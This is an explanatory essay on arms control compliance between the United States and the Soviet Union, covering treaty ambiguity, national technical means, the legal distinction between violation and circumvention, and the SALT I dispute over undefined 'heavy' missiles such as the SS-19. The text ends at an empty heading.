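# Treaty ambiguity and technical anomalies mistaken for deliberate cheating

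## How compliance with arms limits is watched and judged

Arms control agreements commit states to limit, give up or stop testing certain weapons. The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave no court or inspectorate authority over the parties. As Podvig and Woolf explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019), each government gathered evidence about the other and decided for itself whether the other was complying. Accusations of cheating recurred. Some were right, some were wrong, and some were never settled, often because the rule was unclear or the measurement poor.

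Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, described one such case in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, a mobile Soviet missile. The Soviet Union had agreed by treaty three years earlier to eliminate its own SS-23s, and the United States was surprised to learn that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of them a party to the treaty, had some too. The Soviet Union was in breach if it had kept control of these missiles, but arguably not if it had truly given them away, because it then no longer possessed them. It might also have given them away to keep a banned weapon within reach. In February 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration declared that the Soviet failure to mention the missiles amounted to negotiating in bad faith. This was a fair complaint, since Soviet negotiators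 had insisted on provisions for American missiles in allied hands. American officials later found that each SS-23 had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead, which is suspicious but does not settle who "possessed" the missiles.

### The agreements

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and led to two agreements, together called SALT I, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years and also capped submarine launchers. The United States then had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Both sides could modernize their launchers within specific dimensions, according to the State Department history in the Atomic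 Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty forbade a defense of the whole national territory but let each side defend two sites against missiles, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower limits on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs). President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and neither side ratified it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), both sides still treated it as a political commitment until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned it, citing Soviet violations.

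The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which covered the SS-23, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 "attributed" warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Because START did not count some bomber weapons, a side could lawfully deploy 8,000 or 9,000 warheads. New START, from 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia stopped taking part in much of its verification in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Nothing had replaced it by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should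 have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Two further treaties limit nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibits American and Soviet underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but it has not entered into force. All 44 named states must ratify it first, and only 35 had done so as of May 2025.

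### National technical means

Under both SALT I agreements, each side relied on its own satellites, radars, seismic stations and listening posts to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide things from them. The agreements called these systems "national technical means of verification" but did not define the phrase. A study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, partly defends this vagueness because it spared the negotiators a long quarrel over arbitrary limits and left room for new technology, but warns that it can cause serious trouble when a compliance question arises.

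The first four rows below draw mainly on *SALT II* (1979), in which the psychologist Thomas Milburn and his research associate Kenneth Watman went through the American sensors one by one for a mock Senate hearing on the treaty. The limits of photography come partly from Charles Kupperman, a critic of the treaty, in Bennett and Kupperman's *The Battle Over Verification* (1979).

| Source of data | What it can show | Where it fails |
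|---|---|---|
| Satellite photography | Silos, submarines under construction, missiles in transit, down to roughly six inches to a foot | Cloud and turbulence; anything inside a building or under canvas; a cruise missile's range or type of warhead |
| Infrared sensors | Launch plumes, activity at night, objects under camouflage | About a tenth as sharp as ordinary photographs |
| Radar | A test missile's path, size and shape, in any weather | The Earth's curvature blocks line-of-sight radars, so they need sites near the flight path |
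| Intercepted telemetry (performance data a missile radios to the ground in a test) | Fuel flow and other readings, from which analysts work out range and throw-weight, the weight the missile can deliver | The testing state can encrypt it |
| Seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and air-sampling stations | The time and place of an explosion; radioactive traces that escape from it | Analysts have to infer an explosion's size, and for a faint signal its very nature |

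Photographs can be used to count weapons but show little about how they perform, so observing missile tests is very important. Experts disagreed even about how much detail the photographs showed. Paul Bennett, an arms control specialist who supported SALT II, told newspaper readers that American satellite cameras could pick out a golf ball. Milburn and Watman, who also supported the treaty, put the best resolution at several times that size. In 1979 the United States had just lost its monitoring stations in Iran, which tracked Soviet test missiles early in flight. Kupperman thought this loss had virtually destroyed the American ability to judge booster power and throw-weight. Bennett thought other radars and satellites could make up for most of the loss, though he conceded that the stations in Turkey missed some valuable data.

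Milburn and Watman also tried to estimate the chance that a new weapon would go undetected. A weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch all but the research. If it had only an even chance of noticing each of the other four stages, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. This assumes that a state able to hide one stage would still have only an even chance of hiding the next, which is optimistic. The calculation also covers only missed cheating, not how often something innocent picked up by the same sensors would look like a new weapon.

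From the late 1980s, the treaties added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. In New START's first eleven months, American teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russian teams carried out 17 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. These measures last only as long as a treaty provides for them, whereas states would run their satellites anyway. Now that New START has ended, each side again watches the other largely from outside, helped by two older agreements on giving notice of missile launches and bomber exercises.

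### Monitoring, verification and findings

Monitoring establishes what happened, verification compares it with the rule, and a finding is what a government then declares. In the case of the East German missiles, monitoring was the easiest step because East Germany had announced them. Verification stalled over the meaning of "possess", and the 1991 finding was about Soviet conduct in the negotiations.

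In Washington, the intelligence agencies supply the facts about compliance and the State Department leads the judgment. The same division appeared in the debate over SALT II. The Senate's intelligence committee reported on how well the United States could monitor the treaty. *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a White House statement from that October, used the committee's findings to support the administration's conclusion that the treaty was "adequately verifiable". The Congressional Research Service calls the step from evidence to judgment "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Political leaders have to decide even though the evidence will nearly always have gaps and the treaty text may not cover the case.

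The official terms for noncompliance leave some room for doubt. In the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual report to Congress, a "violation" is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's obligations. Where the facts or the law remain uncertain, the department uses the term "compliance concern". Earlier administrations expressed doubt with adverbs. According to the State Department's edition of *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan reported in December 1985 that the Soviet Union "has violated" both SALT I agreements, SALT II and several other commitments, but only that it "has likely violated" the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a qualifier that headlines can easily omit.

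Nothing in the department's definition requires intent. A state can violate a treaty through carelessness or through an honest misreading. Cheating is narrower: a violation that the state commits knowingly and then conceals or denies. (Conduct that defeats a treaty's purpose without breaking its text is something else again.)

The published record is also lopsided, because the best-documented accusations come mostly from the United States. DeSutter, writing in The Foreign Service Journal, called it the only country that formally assessed other countries' compliance, and doubted that it would do so if Congress had not required it. The State Department also judges American conduct. For 2024 it found the United States in full compliance, which may well be correct but is a government's assessment of itself.

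### Five questions behind an accusation

Anyone who accuses a state of cheating has judged, at least implicitly, what happened, what the rule requires, whether the act falls under the rule, whether the state acted knowingly, and how much the act matters. A mistake on any one of these points can produce a false charge.

The most familiar mistakes in judging compliance are mistakes about what happened. Kupperman complained in 1979 that the United States had a substantial error rate in estimating the number, quality and growth of Soviet weapons, and he therefore expected Soviet cheating to go unnoticed. His concern was reasonable, but estimates can also be too high, which can make a lawful force look like a violation.

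Both sides may agree on every fact and still interpret the treaty differently. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early compliance concerns to vague or ambiguous wording. A government that treats its own reading as the only possible one will see bad faith in a state that is just following a different reading.

Sometimes the rule is clear but the object is hard to identify. The Soviet SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile, which SALT II's ceiling on launchers did not cover. It consisted of the first two stages of the three-stage SS-16, an ICBM that the Soviet Union had agreed not to produce, test or deploy, and the two missiles used identical mobile launchers. Even a sharp photograph of a launcher could not show whether it was for the permitted missile or the forbidden one.

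Knowledge and motive are even harder to establish because no sensor records them. Milburn and Watman distrusted claims about Soviet motives that rested on doctrine, since "opposite motives can lead to the same behavior." A preemptive attack, for example, may serve defensive or offensive ends. They thought the Soviet record of taking or avoiding risks was a better guide. They also proposed that evidence need only cause unease to justify raising a question, and that the Soviet reply then becomes evidence too. This seems a sensible rule for when to ask a question, for instance in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private US-Soviet body for such questions, but it would be reckless as a rule for when to accuse.

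Judging compliance also means deciding how much an act matters. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch breaches of no military importance, because it considered letting them pass politically damaging. Either standard is defensible, but accusers can misjudge intent when they overrate an act's military value and conclude that it must have been deliberate because it would have been so useful.

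An analyst's starting assumption affects how they judge compliance. They may assume that the other side wants to evade the limits or that it intends to keep them, and the Congressional Research Service observes that this choice may reflect the political climate of the time. How much a piece of evidence should change the analyst's suspicion is a question of probability, but the political climate often determines how suspicious they are to begin with.

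### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the doubt lies in the wording of the rule and some in the measurement. Six kinds recur.

- An undefined term. Negotiators use a word such as "heavy" or "possess" without agreeing on what it covers. Kupperman made this complaint about "missile launcher" and "heavy bomber" in SALT II.
- A subjective standard. SALT II banned hiding telemetry when doing so would impede verification, but it did not specify which data verification needed. The state running the test decided.
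- A limit finer than the measurement. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM and used differences of five percent to decide what counted as new. If the observer's own error is about that large, the measurement cannot settle whether a missile is new.
- An exception that depends on purpose. The ABM Treaty restricted where a party could build large radars to warn of missile attack, but permitted radars for tracking objects in space. A photograph of the building is weak evidence of what its owner means to do with it.
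- A biased instrument. Seismic stations record ground motion, and analysts convert it into explosive yield. If the conversion runs high, one lawful test after another comes out above 150 kilotons, and averaging more tests does not help.
- A signal too weak to identify. Under a ban on all nuclear explosions even a tiny one counts, and a tiny one can be hard to tell from a small earthquake. The international monitoring network supplies data and leaves the interpretation to its member states. The issue is a live one: as New START lapsed in February 2026, the United States accused China of covert nuclear tests, as Isachenkov and Keaten (2026) reported.

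## Violation, circumvention and loophole

By 1985 the Soviet Union had converted a dismantled ballistic missile submarine into a longer one armed with long-range cruise missiles. SALT I limited ballistic missiles on submarines but not cruise missiles. *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a White House directive from February 1985, concluded that the conversion was not a violation, though it considered the new submarine about as threatening as the old one. Other American lists of Soviet misconduct from those years were less careful and mixed lawful acts and broken promises with treaty violations.

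### Telling them apart

An act is a violation if it breaks a binding obligation in the treaty's text. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union could have more than 740 launch tubes on modern submarines only if it dismantled an older launcher for each additional tube. In 1976 it put new submarines to sea before it had dismantled enough old launchers. This was a violation, whether officials had planned the delay or had just fallen behind.

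Circumvention complies with an agreement's text but defeats its purpose. The usual example is the SS-19, a missile much bigger than the "light" one it replaced, which the Soviet Union could deploy because the two sides had never agreed on what counted as "heavy". An agreement's purpose is harder to establish than its text, because the parties may have signed for different reasons. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens who advised the president, wrote in 1984 that the SS-19 defeated the "stated U.S. object and purpose" of limiting throw-weight. But the Soviet Union would not put that purpose in writing, so it was not clearly the purpose of the agreement.

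A loophole is a gap or exception in the rules that permits an act, and it can be identified by pointing to the words, or the missing words, that create it. For example, SALT I did not cover cruise missiles, and chip makers have designed AI chips to fall just below American export limits. Circumvention often uses a loophole, but using an exception is not always circumvention. The ABM Treaty made an exception for radars that track satellites, and a Soviet radar that really did so would have fit the purpose of that exception.

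The test of the text should come first, because an accuser who starts from the purpose can find fault with almost any new weapon.

Ignoring the other side's unilateral statement is neither a violation nor, by itself, a circumvention. On 20 May 1972 the American delegation declared that deploying mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the objectives of the Interim Agreement (Heritage Foundation, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, 1978). The agreement itself limited only fixed launchers, so the Soviet Union could have deployed a mobile missile against American wishes without violating anything it had signed.

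A government's own promises matter more. In March 1982 Brezhnev declared a moratorium on completing SS-20 launchers in the European part of the Soviet Union, and in May he specified that this meant an end to building launch positions. The Committee said that construction continued until November 1983 and counted this as a breach of a unilateral commitment. Steven Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, described such cases as changes in stated military plans. Which description fits depends on whether the government made a commitment to others or only announced what it expected to do. Brezhnev's moratorium looks more like a commitment, so Miller's description seems too generous, but he was right that no treaty required the moratorium.

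### Rules for reading a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which entered into force in 1980, provides the rules for choosing between two governments' readings of a provision. Neither superpower had ratified it by 1984, but the Committee noted that both regarded it as a statement of customary law. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret it in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and anything the parties agreed on in connection with the treaty. A treaty's purpose therefore helps to choose between meanings that the words can bear, but does not add a rule that they leave out.

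Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements, and their later practice if it shows that they agree on the meaning. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the negotiating record as a supplementary source, either to confirm a reading or to decide on one if article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous, obscure or plainly absurd.

These rules give different results for two American complaints about mobile weapons. The ABM Treaty banned mobile components of missile defenses. During the negotiations, both delegations agreed that this ruled out radars and launchers that were not "permanent fixed types", so the Committee treated this reading as binding when it accused the Soviet Union of deploying a movable radar on the Kamchatka peninsula. The Soviet Union had not agreed to the American statement on mobile ICBMs. That statement is at most part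 of the negotiating record, and it supports the Soviet side because it acknowledges that the two delegations had deferred the question to later talks.

The Committee also accused the Soviet Union of bad faith for neither accepting nor contesting six unilateral American declarations in SALT I, though it conceded that the declarations were not binding. This charge is weak because, if silence counted as bad faith, either side could pressure the other into accepting its reading merely by announcing it.

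A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has a lighter duty. Under Article 18, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Reagan administration applied this rule to SALT II in a January 1984 report to Congress, which the Reagan Library (1984) has published in summary. Since the United States had made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify, the administration classed Soviet encryption of missile telemetry as a violation of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards. Strictly, only the earlier encryption could be a violation, and even then it would have to be shown to defeat the purpose of the whole treaty, which breaking one clause does not necessarily do.

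Not every violation entitles the other side to leave a treaty. Under article 60, a party to a bilateral treaty may terminate or suspend it over a "material breach", which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The Committee applied the term much more widely, to circumventions and broken unilateral commitments as well. But a circumvention by definition violates no provision, so it is hard to see how it could meet article 60's definition. American officials later argued over whether to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach.

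The negotiators of SALT II tried to make circumvention a breach of the treaty itself. In article XII of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". This clause might have covered a transfer such as that of the SS-23s to East Germany if SALT II had applied to those missiles. But article XII does not define circumvention, so the parties would still have had to argue about purpose. Article XVII was more practical. The negotiators evidently expected some problems that nobody intended, so they referred "situations which may be considered ambiguous" and cases of unintended interference with monitoring to the Standing Consultative Commission.

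### How the administration graded its charges

In January 1984 the administration reported on seven issues. A year later it reviewed those seven and added twelve more. The grades below are from the February 1985 directive.

| Grade | Charge | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The Krasnoyarsk radar | Continued construction and no credible alternative explanation; a year earlier the finding was "almost certainly" |
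| Violation | Testing the SS-25 as a second new type of ICBM | Two years of tests; a year earlier the finding was "probable" |
| Probable violation | Keeping the banned SS-16 at Plesetsk | "Somewhat ambiguous" evidence and no definitive conclusion |
| Likely violation | Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Ambiguities in the pattern of testing and uncertain verification |
| Ambiguous | Rapid reloading of missile-defense launchers | Available evidence did not settle compliance |
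| Insufficient evidence | Upgrading air-defense missiles to stop ballistic missiles | Too little to assess compliance |
| Not a violation | The converted submarine | Lawful, but a threat |

The administration attached no numbers to "probable" or "likely", and in both cases it admitted in January 1984 that it could not reach a definitive conclusion. None of the seven original charges became weaker over the year. The rules also differed in how binding they were. The administration found in both years that the Soviet Union had violated the Helsinki Final Act by giving inadequate notice of a large military exercise in 1981, but it acknowledged that the Final Act was only a political commitment. A confident finding of "violation" in these documents can therefore concern a promise that was not legally binding.

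### The Committee's seventeen breaches

The General Advisory Committee examined Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983 under 26 agreements and numerous unilateral commitments. It found no compliance questions in about half of the Soviet Union's documentary commitments. For the rest, it listed 17 breaches in which it had high confidence and 15 areas of suspicious activity.

Its chairman was William Graham, a defense consultant, and its members included the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld. According to TIME's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, most members were hawks and arms control skeptics, and the study drew heavily on material from David Sullivan, a former CIA employee who specialized in collecting evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the SALT agreements. Reagan held on to the report for ten months before sending Congress a summary in October 1984. In his covering letter, which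 the Reagan Library has published, he noted that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the report's methods or conclusions.

A government may refuse to open a lawful missile program to its main adversary, so its refusal is weak evidence of guilt. The Committee underrated this motive for secrecy when it argued that in most cases the Soviet Union could easily have disproved the allegations if they had been false.

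Miller, who taught defense studies at MIT, objected that the list contained only a few real cases of cheating and that most of it consisted of circumventions or broken unilateral commitments. The Committee, however, classed eleven of the seventeen cases as violations or probable violations, four as broken unilateral commitments and two as circumventions. Miller is closer to being right if only treaties in force count, because that reduces the eleven to seven. Of the four excluded cases, one concerned the Helsinki Final Act, one concerned a convention on mines and incendiary weapons that the Soviet Union had signed but not ratified, and two rested on the unratified SALT II.

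Miller also pointed out that the Soviet Union had admitted several of the real violations, had been unable to meet the deadline, and had eventually complied. The delay in dismantling old launchers fits this description. According to the State Department, as relayed by the Heritage Foundation, Soviet officials acknowledged that they were late with 41 launchers before the Americans could raise the matter. They also agreed to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until the work was finished. The Committee wrote instead that they admitted the excess when asked and then failed to speed up, and concluded that the delay was probably a deliberate challenge to American verification. If the State Department was right about who spoke first, Soviet officials would have had little reason to volunteer the delay if they were testing whether the Americans were watching.

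The Committee and the administration classified the same alleged Soviet chemical attacks in Afghanistan differently, one as circumvention and the other as a violation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war, but when the Soviet Union ratified it in 1928, it reserved the right not to be bound toward states outside the Protocol. Thirty-three of the 118 parties had made such reservations. Afghanistan was not a party, so the Committee concluded that the attacks there circumvented the Protocol without breaching it. The Committee did note that in 1949 the Soviet Union convicted twelve Japanese servicemen of germ warfare, though Japan was not then a party either. This makes the Soviet position look inconsistent, but one government's practice does not establish an agreed meaning. The administration found that the attacks violated customary law. Both the Committee and the administration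 treated these attacks and others in Southeast Asia as established, although scientists outside the government later traced the "yellow rain" reported in Southeast Asia to bee droppings.

Politicians' lists could be even looser. *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure, 1984), a Senate speech with lists attached, includes a broken Brezhnev pledge on mobile missiles among the "violations and circumventions" of the Interim Agreement. It also includes silos whose design was too similar to that of missile silos, although the United States had closed that question in early 1977 after concluding that the Soviet Union was using the silos in question as launch control facilities.

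The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 1978 that such legal sorting could obscure what mattered. In its view, the gaps in SALT I reflected Soviet interest in weapons already in development or soon to be tested, rather than accidents of negotiation, and showed what the Soviet Union thought it could exploit, legally or not. The timing of the weapons programs supports this argument. But the paper also acknowledged that the SS-19 had broken only the American idea of the agreement's spirit, and that deliberately ambiguous language helped to accommodate both countries' forces. When a state openly refuses a definition, the other side should expect it to use the resulting gap and should try to close that gap in the next agreement, but using it is not cheating.

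### Why states fall short

The Heritage argument assumes that conduct near the limits of a treaty is calculated. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that much noncompliance is not, and proposed three more common explanations. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so a state can act on a reading that others reject. A government may lack the capacity to do what it promised. And some obligations take years to carry out, so a state assessed early will be found out of compliance.

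Chayes and Chayes also gave reasons to expect states to comply by default. Reconsidering every obligation is expensive, bureaucracies tend to follow established rules, and states have usually shaped a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. They presented default compliance as a working assumption that nobody could prove by counting. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The same problem affects the Committee's finding that about half of Soviet commitments raised no questions, because agreements are not equal units and it is unclear whether half is a good or bad record.

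They thought that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of overall compliance, given the interests it protects. Reagan took the opposite position in his February 1985 message to Congress, insisting on strict compliance with every provision (Reagan Library, 1985). The capacity argument is also weaker for superpower arms control than for areas such as pollution, because a government owns its missiles but may struggle to control thousands of factories.

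The best-known reply is *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), in which George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows, and so does the punishment needed to deter it. Chayes and Chayes had themselves mentioned that parties to the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Simmons's *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010) points out that separating a treaty's effect from states' motives for signing it is difficult in any field.

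In arms control, Chayes and Chayes would predict disputes where the wording is vague or the deadlines are tight, and would expect talks and better information to resolve many of them. Downs and his colleagues would predict good compliance with limits that require little sacrifice, and poor compliance with limits that block a weapon a state badly wants, unless cheating is punished. The Committee's record could fit either prediction. The agreements with a clean record were mostly about avoiding accidental war or limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, while the recurring breaches involved limits on the quantity, quality, use or location of Soviet arms. Downs and his colleagues would expect this pattern, but those limits also needed the most technical definitions, which leaves more room for honest disagreement.

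Cases with clear rules are better tests. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons outright, but the Soviet Union kept a large secret program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Downs's account fits this case much better than vague wording or a slow timetable does. The Soviet Union also broke a clear numerical rule on valuable weapons when it dismantled launchers late in 1976, but the two governments dealt with this in the Standing Consultative Commission without sanctions, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

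## A limit on "heavy" missiles with no agreed definition

The dispute over the SS-19 began with an older missile, the SS-9, the largest in the Soviet force in 1972. A large missile can carry a heavy payload, and once engineers can divide that payload into several accurate warheads, one missile can threaten several silos. The United States kept its most accurate missiles, the Minutemen, in silos. The *SALT II* chapter of the Pentagon's official history describes the fear that a couple of hundred such Soviet missiles could destroy the Minutemen in a surprise attack. The president could then have retaliated against little except Soviet cities, which would have invited attacks on American cities.

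The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, thought such a strike extremely unlikely, the Air Force considered the danger greatly exaggerated, and the National Security Council's analysts pointed out that American submarines could still retaliate. This disagreement matters for the later accusations because people who already expected a disarming strike had more reason to see a sinister purpose in a larger Soviet missile.

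A state with a fixed number of launchers can still increase the danger by putting larger missiles in existing silos. Article II of SALT I's Interim Agreement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, tried to prevent this by forbidding the parties to convert "land-based launchers for light ICBMs", or launchers for types that entered service before 1964, into launchers for newer "heavy ICBMs". The text defines neither "light" nor "heavy". Article IV allows modernization and replacement within the agreement's limits, so a new missile that was not heavy was lawful. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* explains in its introduction to the text that article II kept the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, but it gives no size threshold.

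### The negotiation

The American delegation proposed to count any missile larger than 70 cubic meters as heavy. This was roughly the size of the SS-11, the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation refused. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on SALT I and then became the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, described these negotiations to senators in a secret hearing, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal believed the Soviet delegation knew how big the SS-19 would be and would not sign a definition that outlawed it.

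The Americans had some warning too. Senator Charles Percy said at the hearing that the Soviets had told the Americans during the talks about a coming missile midway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal described this as a conversation between two advisers, not an official statement. But he said the American team was "clearly aware" that new missiles were coming and would probably be larger.

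On 19 May 1972, a week before the signing, Kissinger (1972) passed on a Soviet complaint that the American delegation was moving too slowly. The Soviets had listed the definition of heavy missiles among the remaining issues, and President Nixon wanted a final agreement by the 24th. A few days later, in *Backchannel Message*, the chief American negotiator, Smith (1972), agreed to state the American definition unilaterally.

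The delegation did so on 26 May, the day of the signing. It regretted that the Soviet side would not agree on a definition and declared that it would treat as heavy any ICBM "having a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then operational on either side. The statement omitted the figure of 70 cubic meters and did not define "significantly". Even if the Soviet Union had accepted the wording, the two sides could still have disagreed about whether a missile of 80 cubic meters was heavy.

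Meanwhile, at the Moscow summit, Nixon and Brezhnev discussed how far modernization could go. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon wanted to define "significantly" as 15 percent so that critics could not tell the Senate that modernization would let a missile double in size. Brezhnev answered that there should be no significant increase in "either silo or missile", and that a unilateral statement would then be unnecessary.

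This is awkward for the Soviet side, because a ban on significant growth in the missile itself would have prohibited the SS-19. But the agreed statement that the two delegations initialed on 26 May covers only silo dimensions, and an offer left out of the signed text is not binding. Still, the offer makes it hard to believe that Brezhnev was unaware of what the Americans cared about.

The two sides also haggled over the wording on silos. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that Foreign Minister Gromyko offered, as a concession, that silos not be "substantially" increased. Kissinger objected that Washington had just approved "significantly," the word the Soviets had used the day before. He asked whether Gromyko would accept 10 to 15 percent, and Gromyko said that "in general" he would. Kissinger complained that five hours of talks had been wasted. On the day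 of the signing, Smith read out the figure of 10 to 15 percent, and Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, confirmed that it matched the Soviet understanding.

### Fifteen percent of what?

The two delegations had agreed on a number but not on what it applied to. The text limits growth to "10-15 percent of the present dimensions" of a silo. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. If the limit applies to each dimension separately, both can grow by 15 percent, and the volume grows by 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). If only one dimension can grow, the volume grows by 15 percent if it is the depth or 32 percent if it is the diameter.

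The Heritage Foundation noticed the problem in 1978, though it put the gain from enlarging either dimension alone at nearly 30 percent, which is about right for diameter but twice the correct figure for depth. It also quoted Paul Nitze, a member of the negotiating team, who had told a Senate committee in 1972 that either one dimension could grow by the full 15 percent or the two could share that increase. Nitze said the background to the negotiations made this clear. It may have been clear to the negotiators, but the agreed sentence does not include this restriction, and a Soviet engineer could have enlarged both dimensions by the full 15 percent and defended the result from the text.

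The two governments closed this gap in SALT II. Article IV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* replaces the percentage limit on dimensions with a 32 percent cap on the growth of a silo's internal volume. Each side could increase depth, diameter or both within that cap. The figure was probably deliberate, since a silo's volume grows by almost exactly that much when its diameter alone grows by 15 percent. The new rule therefore comes close to Nitze's reading for diameter but allows more growth in depth.

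| Change to the silo | Growth in volume | Under SALT I | Under the SALT II cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth up 15% | 15% | Allowed on either reading | Allowed |
| Diameter up 15% | 32.25% | Allowed on either reading | Just over |
| Both up 10% | 33.1% | Allowed only if the limit applies to each dimension separately | Just over |
| Both up 15% | 52.1% | Allowed only if the limit applies to each dimension separately | Well over |
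| Depth up 32% | 32% | Forbidden on either reading | Allowed |

SALT II also defined a silo's "original" volume as its volume on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later. A state therefore could not enlarge a silo by the full amount and then claim a second increase.

But the stricter reading would not have stopped the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation gave the SS-11's volume as 69 cubic meters and the SS-19's as about 100, an increase of some 45 percent, yet it reported that American intelligence had found no silos enlarged beyond the permitted 10 to 15 percent. A missile does not fill its silo, so designers can use the spare room. The defense analyst Colin Gray, whom the Heritage paper quotes, noted a second way around the limit: ejecting the missile with compressed gas can increase the usable diameter of the silo by up to half. Gray concluded that the silo rule did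 not meaningfully restrain the size of light missiles. The SS-19 was larger even without gas ejection, since it fired its engines inside the silo in the conventional way.

Graybeal said the negotiators had chosen the silo rule to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos after they failed to get a limit on missile volume. The rule did that, but he said of the problem of the SS-19 that "no one should have dreamed that it solved it."

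### Washington's reaction

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission until early 1975. Part of the delay was technical. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT support staff, told the senators that analysts could not work out the missile's volume with any precision until some time after the first test. American officials also disagreed about how to approach the problem.

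American officials tended to sort new Soviet missiles by their resemblance to old ones. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, from before the Soviet Union had tested independently aimed warheads, records a briefer describing two new liquid-fueled missiles, "one of the SS-11 and one of the SS-9 class". This works as long as every new missile clearly belongs in one class or the other. A missile about halfway between them could go in either, and article II provided no way to choose.

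The United States finally made only a narrow complaint, telling the Soviets that the SS-19 was inconsistent with its unilateral statement of 1972, which they had never accepted. A State Department report of July 1979, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, says the missile's size was "not a violation" of the Interim Agreement. The department explained that the United States had raised the issue to stress how much it cared about the distinction between light and heavy missiles. The Commission then set the matter aside because the SALT II delegations were negotiating the same dividing line, and Graybeal thought that bargaining over it in two places could mean making concessions for it twice.

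By then the SS-19, though called "light," had become one of the threats that article II was meant to limit. The Soviet Union had tested it with six independently aimed warheads, compared with ten on the SS-18, the heavy missile that replaced the SS-9. James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, worried about both missiles.

### The charge of cheating

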